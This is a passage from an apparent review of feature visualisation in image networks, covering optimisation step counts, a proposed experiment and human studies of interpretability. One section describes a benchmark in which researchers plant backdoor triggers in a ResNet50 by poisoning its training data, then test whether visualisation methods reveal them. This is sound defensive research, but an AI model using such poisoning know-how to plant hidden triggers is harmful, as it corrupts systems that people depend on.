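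He attributes this variety to the larger size, and the richer detail and colour to the extra steps. That is plausible, since a bigger image has room for more objects, but the comparison changes both settings at once. Separating their effects would take two more sets of images, one at the original size with 10,000 steps and one at the larger size with 2,000. Size could also affect how many steps a search needs. A larger image has more positions in the network's last layer, so if the network averages over them, each one contributes less to the gradient.

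Carloni also repeated the search six times for each of several classes, with the same starting noise, settings and random seed, and the images still differed. Some of the difference between an image at 2,000 steps and another at 10,000 may therefore be due to chance.

*FAME* (2026) describes a related method that uses optimisation to produce a heatmap of the important regions in a photograph. Its results are closer to the pattern Webb and colleagues saw. After one step, the heatmap was coarse and often missed the object. It became stable between about 75 and 200 steps, and steps beyond 300 mainly added activation in the background. These results were also judged by eye, and they concern heatmaps, so the step counts do not apply to feature visualisation.

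### Predictive power

Experiments with human participants generally compare one kind of image with another without varying the step count. For example, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* compares *Feature Visualization*'s images with photographs from the dataset and with no images at all. We can't infer from such a comparison whether the same images would have worked better after 200 steps, or after 20,000.

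Extra steps may exaggerate the feature, as a caricature does, and make it easier for people to spot, but they may also obscure it with patterns that never occur in photographs. Carloni noticed human fingers in his images for "hammer" and "nail" after 1,000 steps, half the number he used elsewhere, so at least some useful clues appear without a very long optimisation.

Reinbold and Westermann's method is the best case for convergence on this measure, if a mathematical procedure counts as the predictor. It recovers the direction, which anyone with access to the network can use to compute the activation for any new image. Human viewers can't check whether hundreds of derivatives cancel, so exact convergence probably doesn't help them.

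Images from intermediate steps may be more informative than images from additional steps at the end. The two earlier units, f(x) = x and g(x) = x²⁰, have identical maximising images. A search that starts at x = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1 reaches the maximum of f in five steps. For g, the gradient at 0.5 is only about 0.00004, so the search barely moves. Someone who sees several images from each search, along with their activations, can tell the two units apart.

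### Published step counts

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which studies networks that control robots or other agents, uses the shortest search here, at 20 steps. Each step includes random scaling, a random shift and a blur.

| Work | Steps | Optimiser and step size |
|---|---|---|
| *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* | 20 | Gradient ascent, every step 0.1 long |
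| Gathers and colleagues | 250 | Gradient ascent, same rate for all methods |
| Xplique, default for MACO | 256 | Nadam, a variant of Adam, at 1.0 |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | 1,000 | Gradient ascent |
| Reinbold and Westermann, smaller networks | 1,100 | Adam, then L-BFGS |
| Carloni, standard setting | 2,000 | Learning rates from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *Feature Visualization* | 2,560 | Adam at 0.05 |
| Reinbold and Westermann, GoogLeNet | 3,500 | Adam, then L-BFGS |

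The largest step count is 175 times the smallest, but the number of steps is a poor guide to how far an image has moved. The 20-step search rescales every gradient to the same length, so the gradient steps can move the image by at most 20 × 0.1 = 2 units in total. For comparison, a 64 by 64 colour image of random values between 0 and 1 has a norm of about 64. The result therefore depends a good deal on the repeated blurring, which removes most of the starting noise and makes a weak pattern visible.

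At each step, Adam moves each variable by at most roughly the learning rate. A variable can therefore move up to about 128 units over the 2,560 steps in *Feature Visualization*, and up to 256 over Xplique's 256 steps. The units differ because *Feature Visualization* adjusts Fourier coefficients, while Xplique adjusts phases, where a full turn is only about 6.3.

Gathers and colleagues, Carloni, and Reinbold and Westermann based their step counts on different signs of convergence. None of these signs shows that the final image is the most natural or most informative one produced during the search.

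### A fair test of the step count

No published study seems to have varied the step count across single units, direction vectors and Fourier parametrisations. Reinbold and Westermann compared searches over pixels with two kinds of Fourier search, but gave each network a fixed number of steps. Their method recovered directions about equally well from all three searches, although the pictures looked quite different. When they dropped the cosine term from the objective, the method often failed in layers with many channels. There is therefore only partial evidence that extra steps make images more faithful, or that they do harm.

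An experiment on GoogLeNet could fill the gap as follows.

1. Choose 40 channels and 40 direction vectors, spread over several layers.
2. Maximise the mean activation for the channels, and both the dot product and the combined score for the directions.
3. Run every search over pixels and over scaled Fourier coefficients, with and without random transformations, and from five random seeds.
4. Save the image after 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 steps.
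5. Score every saved image for activation and for likeness of processing, and a selection of them for predictive power.

This design requires 2,400 searches and about 9.8 million steps. Reinbold and Westermann's searches on GoogLeNet took 17.3 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card. At the same speed per step, all the searches would take about 14 hours, so computing time is no obstacle.

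The optimiser should run to step 4,096 without a restart, because restarting Adam can lead to a different image. A recipe with a schedule, however, needs a separate run for each step count. If Xplique's schedule of shrinking crops were stretched over 4,096 steps, the crops at step 256 would still measure about 47 per cent of the image size, whereas a complete 256-step run would already have reached 5 per cent.

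Comparing objectives at equal step counts shows what each achieves with a given amount of computing, but it favours the one that increases activation fastest. The experiment should therefore also compare them at equal relative activation, for example when each image first activates its target as strongly as the ten strongest natural exemplars do on average. For directions, the dot-product images and the combined-score images would need to be scored with the same formula.

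In the toy unit, the searches with and without a penalty produce very different images after 2,000 steps, but nearly the same image at equal activation. After 2,000 steps, the search without a penalty has reached (1, 20) and the search with a penalty has reached (1, 0.2). The penalised image has an activation of 0.52, a level the other search passed after about 24 steps, at roughly (0.92, 0.24).

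Likeness of processing should be measured with the layer-by-layer comparison that Geirhos and colleagues used, including its baselines for related and unrelated photographs. For a channel or direction in the middle of the network, the natural exemplars would replace photographs of a class, and the comparison would cover only the layers before the target. Scores from the five seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. Carloni's repeated searches suggest that this variation could be considerable.

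Measuring predictive power takes the most effort. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* provides a suitable task, similar to Fel and colleagues' task with partly covered photographs. Seeing visualisations raised accuracy by only about 8 percentage points over seeing none, so the difference between two step counts is probably smaller. Reliably detecting a difference of 3 points would take roughly 3,900 answers for each step count, even if all the answers were independent.

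It would make sense to limit this part to three step counts and choose them before anyone looks at the images. Another group of participants could see all five saved images in order, with the activation of each. If that group did best, researchers would gain more from publishing the stages of a search than from running it longer.

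## Whether the images help people predict or find what a network does

The most direct way to measure a visualisation's predictive power is to show it to people and ask what the network will do. In three published experiments, participants predicted which of two images would activate a unit more. In a fourth, participants tried to identify faults that researchers had planted in a network. The feature visualisations all came from the 2017 recipe in *Feature Visualization*, adapted versions of it or related software, so the experiments test that generation of methods.

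### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested people's understanding of channels in InceptionV1.

1. The participant saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it very little. These reference images were either all synthetic or all photographs.
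2. Two new photographs appeared between them, one from the top of the channel's range and one from the bottom.
3. The participant picked the photograph that they thought activated the channel strongly.
4. The screen showed the right answer.

Ten people who already knew about convolutional networks answered questions on 45 channels. They were right 82 ± 4 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 ± 2 per cent with photographs (margins are two standard errors). They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt more confident. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing.

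The team repeated the comparison with 23 people, ten of them experts, and 80 channels. The score hardly changed for photographs, at 91 per cent, but was only 72 per cent for synthetic images. Photographs therefore seem to help more than synthetic images, although the size of the gap is less certain. Experts did no better than lay people. In the earlier experiment, channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

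Publications often show a single visualisation per unit. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65 ± 5 per cent with a synthetic image and 73 ± 4 per cent with a photograph.

Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy, to find out how helpful the images could be at best. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, so a participant could get a perfect score while knowing nothing about the middle of that range. For example, a participant could answer correctly for the earlier units x and x²⁰ without noticing that they differ.

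The reference photographs also had an advantage because they came from the same dataset as the right answer and from the same end of the channel's range. If nine references show a bird on a branch and so does one of the new photographs, the participant can choose it without knowing whether the channel responds to birds or branches. The team replies that people mainly want to explain how networks handle natural images, which is a fair defence of the task as a test of prediction. But the task doesn't test Olah and colleagues' claim that optimisation can show which of the two the channel responds to.

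### Covering part of a photograph

Much of the same team designed a second task for this purpose in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They reasoned that someone who knows what activates a unit should be able to predict how its activation changes when part of the image disappears.

Experimenters made two copies of each of a set of photographs that strongly activate a channel, and covered part of each copy with a plain square 40 per cent as wide and as high as the image. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy that they thought activated the channel more.

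The experiment covered 18 channels of InceptionV1 and five kinds of reference, with 50 online participants for each kind. Two of the researchers also did the task under all five conditions, to give a rough upper limit on human performance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 |
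| Photographs | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most activating part | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |
| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |

The paper's abstract gives 68 ± 4 per cent for synthetic images, a difference too small to matter. Among the online participants, only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

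The modest gain over no references is even smaller when the baseline is a simple rule that uses no information about the channel. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object most visible gives 63 per cent, as does always choosing the copy whose square hides the area with less contrast.

Photographs lost their lead over synthetic images in this task, perhaps because they no longer resembled only one of the two options. But synthetic images did not do better than photographs, although they were supposed to be good for this kind of question. If the synthetic images did isolate the causes of activation, participants could not use that information.

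The square limits how much the result can show, because it can't separate an eye from the face around it or hide a texture that fills the whole picture. The two copies sometimes produced similar activations, and participants tended to do better when the difference between them was larger. Accuracy also varied a good deal between channels, with one clearly below 50 per cent and a few far above the average.

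Fel and colleagues later succeeded with MACO on a similar task, which suggests that the weak performance in 2021 was partly due to the method used to generate the images. However, they tested output units, which are probably easier to recognise than channels in the middle of a network.

### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used a single network from 2014. There was some reason to expect newer networks to be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it might not need to pack as many features into overlapping directions, and each unit might respond to fewer things.

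Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea in 2023. They returned to the task with two separate photographs and applied it to nine networks:

- GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B;
- three versions of ResNet-50, with standard, adversarial and CLIP training;
- two versions of the vision transformer ViT-B, with standard and CLIP training.

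The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (adjustable weights), and their training sets contained about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

With photographs as references, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Participants did worse with ConvNeXt and ViT than with GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs, and they seemed less useful the more accurate the network was at classification.

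That decline may reflect the visualisation method rather than the networks. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that researchers had tuned its settings mainly on GoogLeNet, so it may work less well on other networks. Photographs don't depend on this method, but they did not become more helpful in larger networks either. Poor visualisations are therefore unlikely to explain the main finding that scale did not make units easier to interpret.

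The choice of units is a possible weakness. The team sampled GoogLeNet units only from the last layers of each block, as in the earlier experiments, but sampled more widely in the other convolutional networks. If units at the ends of blocks are clearer, the comparison favoured GoogLeNet.

Accuracy dropped sharply in a harder version of the task, which used photographs with less extreme activations. A score of 80 per cent at the extremes is therefore weak evidence of how well people can predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs.

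### Finding a planted trigger

Researchers also hope to use visualisations to find faults in networks. This is hard to test because without a complete list of a real network's faults, nobody can tell which ones the visualisations fail to reveal. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) solved this problem by planting the faults themselves.

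They gave a ResNet50 some extra training on ImageNet after altering a small share of the images and labels. The network learned to give a particular wrong answer whenever it saw a certain trigger. There were 12 triggers, four of each type:

- a patch pasted into the picture, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network answer "bullfrog";
- a style applied to the whole picture, such as elephant skin, which produces the answer "ice cream";
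- an object that occurs naturally in a photograph, such as a fork, which produces the answer "cicada".

On new images, the patches and styles worked between 82 and 100 per cent of the time, and the natural objects between 31 and 43 per cent. Half of the patches and styles worked only on one class of photograph. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an orangutan but was not meant to affect other classes.

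For each trigger, every method produced 100 images, and the team kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. A separate group of 100 people judged each method. Each person saw the ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

Four of the methods were feature visualisations made with Lucent. They maximised either the logit of the wrong answer or the neurons in the preceding layer that contributed most to that logit. The team combined each objective with two parametrisations, Fourier coefficients and a CPPN. A CPPN is a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, and the search adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels.

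Most of the other methods look for a patch that makes the network give the wrong answer when the patch is pasted into photographs. "Adversarial patch" optimises the patch directly. The robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) method produces it with an image generator, either adjusting the generator's internal activations or retraining the generator. SNAFUE searches a large collection of natural images for the ones the network represents most similarly to the RFLA patches. TABOR is an older method for reconstructing triggers.

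The table shows the percentage of people who chose the right trigger. Each of the middle three columns is an average over four triggers.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, logit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, logit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
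| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA, adjusted activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People shown the Fourier images did no better than guessing. With the same logits and software, people shown CPPN images chose the right answer three times as often. That is a large effect for a change of parametrisation, although it comes from one network and 12 triggers. Some searches for inner neurons failed and left plain grey images, so the poor result for that objective is partly a software problem.

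The comparison between adversarial patches and RFLA bears on the dispute about learned priors. Both methods paste patches into photographs, but RFLA makes its patches with a generator trained on realistic pictures, which Gathers and colleagues would consider a threat to faithfulness. The true trigger is known here, and more people identified it from RFLA's patches, especially for natural objects, so the prior evidently did not hide the trigger in those cases.

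A visualisation can fail this test and still accurately show something that raises the logit. The "cicada" logit rises for both forks and cicadas, so a search that produces a picture of a cicada has met its objective, even though the picture doesn't reveal the response to forks. This is another case of the facet problem, and someone looking for an unknown fault would need several different images and would have to notice the one that doesn't belong.

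Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers may be easier to find than real faults, because networks tend to learn them as unusually strong associations. They also caution against treating failure on this one benchmark as proof that a method has no value.

The benchmark led to a contest that ran from September 2023 to March 2024 with $8,000 in prizes. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* suggests that methods producing varied images may have an advantage. Casper and colleagues' project page also lists four secret natural-object triggers for people to discover.

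### The choices behind the images

The experiments varied the viewers, the networks and the kind of reference image far more than the settings of the search.

Borowski and colleagues maximised the mean activation of a channel with the settings from *Feature Visualization*, which used Fourier coefficients and 2,560 steps. The occlusion experiment used the same method and objective. Neither experiment tested another objective, parametrisation or step count.

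Zimmermann and colleagues let the number of steps differ between networks so that the images would be comparable. They stopped each search based on the activation it had reached relative to a reference value. This is a sensible way to avoid favouring networks in which activation rises quickly, but it keeps the degree of optimisation roughly constant, so it doesn't test the effect of optimising more or less. They also chose not to use an existing method for visualising vision transformers because they found one of its steps hard to justify.

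Only the planted-trigger benchmark tested two objectives with each of two parametrisations. It did not compare step counts, and none of the four experiments visualised direction vectors. If networks spread their features over many units, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, some of the channels that participants struggled with may have had no simple description.

Newer methods have mostly been tested in other ways. The user studies in VITAL and EnergyDPS did not test whether people could predict activations or find planted triggers, so we can't say whether either method would do better than natural exemplars on those tasks.

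### Synthetic images alongside photographs

Supporters of feature visualisation can object that researchers shouldn't have to choose between synthetic images and photographs. They commonly use photographs to see what a unit responds to in practice and synthetic images to work out which part of the photograph matters.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* also tested photographs and synthetic images together. Participants who saw five photographs and four synthetic images were right 67 per cent of the time, the same as with either kind alone. They took an average of 7.8 seconds per answer, compared with 6.1 seconds for photographs only.

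This is evidence against a large benefit from combining synthetic images with photographs, but the experiment didn't quite test what supporters have in mind. The total stayed at nine, so four synthetic images replaced four photographs. A closer test would be to add nine synthetic images to nine photographs and see whether accuracy rises. Any benefit would also be clearer in the easier task with two separate photographs, because reference images make more of a difference there.

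In the trigger benchmark, people chose correctly 49 per cent of the time when shown the output of all nine methods together, including natural images from SNAFUE. The best single method gave 47 per cent, and the difference was not significant. Combining methods can also make a good visualisation less useful. For the smiley emoji, 97 out of 100 people chose correctly from the CPPN images of the logit, but only 70 did so from the full set.

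SNAFUE uses synthetic patches to search for natural ones and shows people only the natural ones. Casper and colleagues designed it partly because machine-generated features are often hard to describe. For natural objects, it did about as well as the synthetic patches it started from (77 per cent against 80), but for pasted patches it did worse. Its success also depends on the collection of images it searches. When the team added the four planted patches to that collection, SNAFUE returned the right patch in its top ten for only two of them.

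### The image or the viewer

A wrong answer can mean that the image lacks the information or that the viewer fails to see it. In the task with two photographs, the same people did better with natural references, so they could recognise what many of the channels respond to. Expertise made no difference, which suggests that more practice with neural networks would not have helped much.

The occlusion experiment also measured agreement between people with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.33 among people who saw photographs, 0.28 among those who saw no reference images, and 0.14 among those who saw synthetic images. Viewers of the same synthetic images apparently drew different conclusions from them.

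Reinbold and Westermann recovered a direction vector mathematically from a finished image, so an image can specify its target quite precisely and still be nearly useless to a person.

None of the 100 people who saw the CPPN images for the "wood grain" trigger chose the right answer. The chance of this if they had all been guessing is about one in 600,000, so something in the images must have drawn them to other options.

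When nobody recognises a planted trigger in a visualisation, either the search failed to produce it or the viewers missed it. Researchers could tell which by running the finished image through the network as it was before the extra training. If the image contains the trigger, its logit for the wrong answer should be much higher in the altered network than in the original. Because an image tends to score highest on the network it was made for, researchers would need to compare this difference with the difference for images made for classes without triggers.
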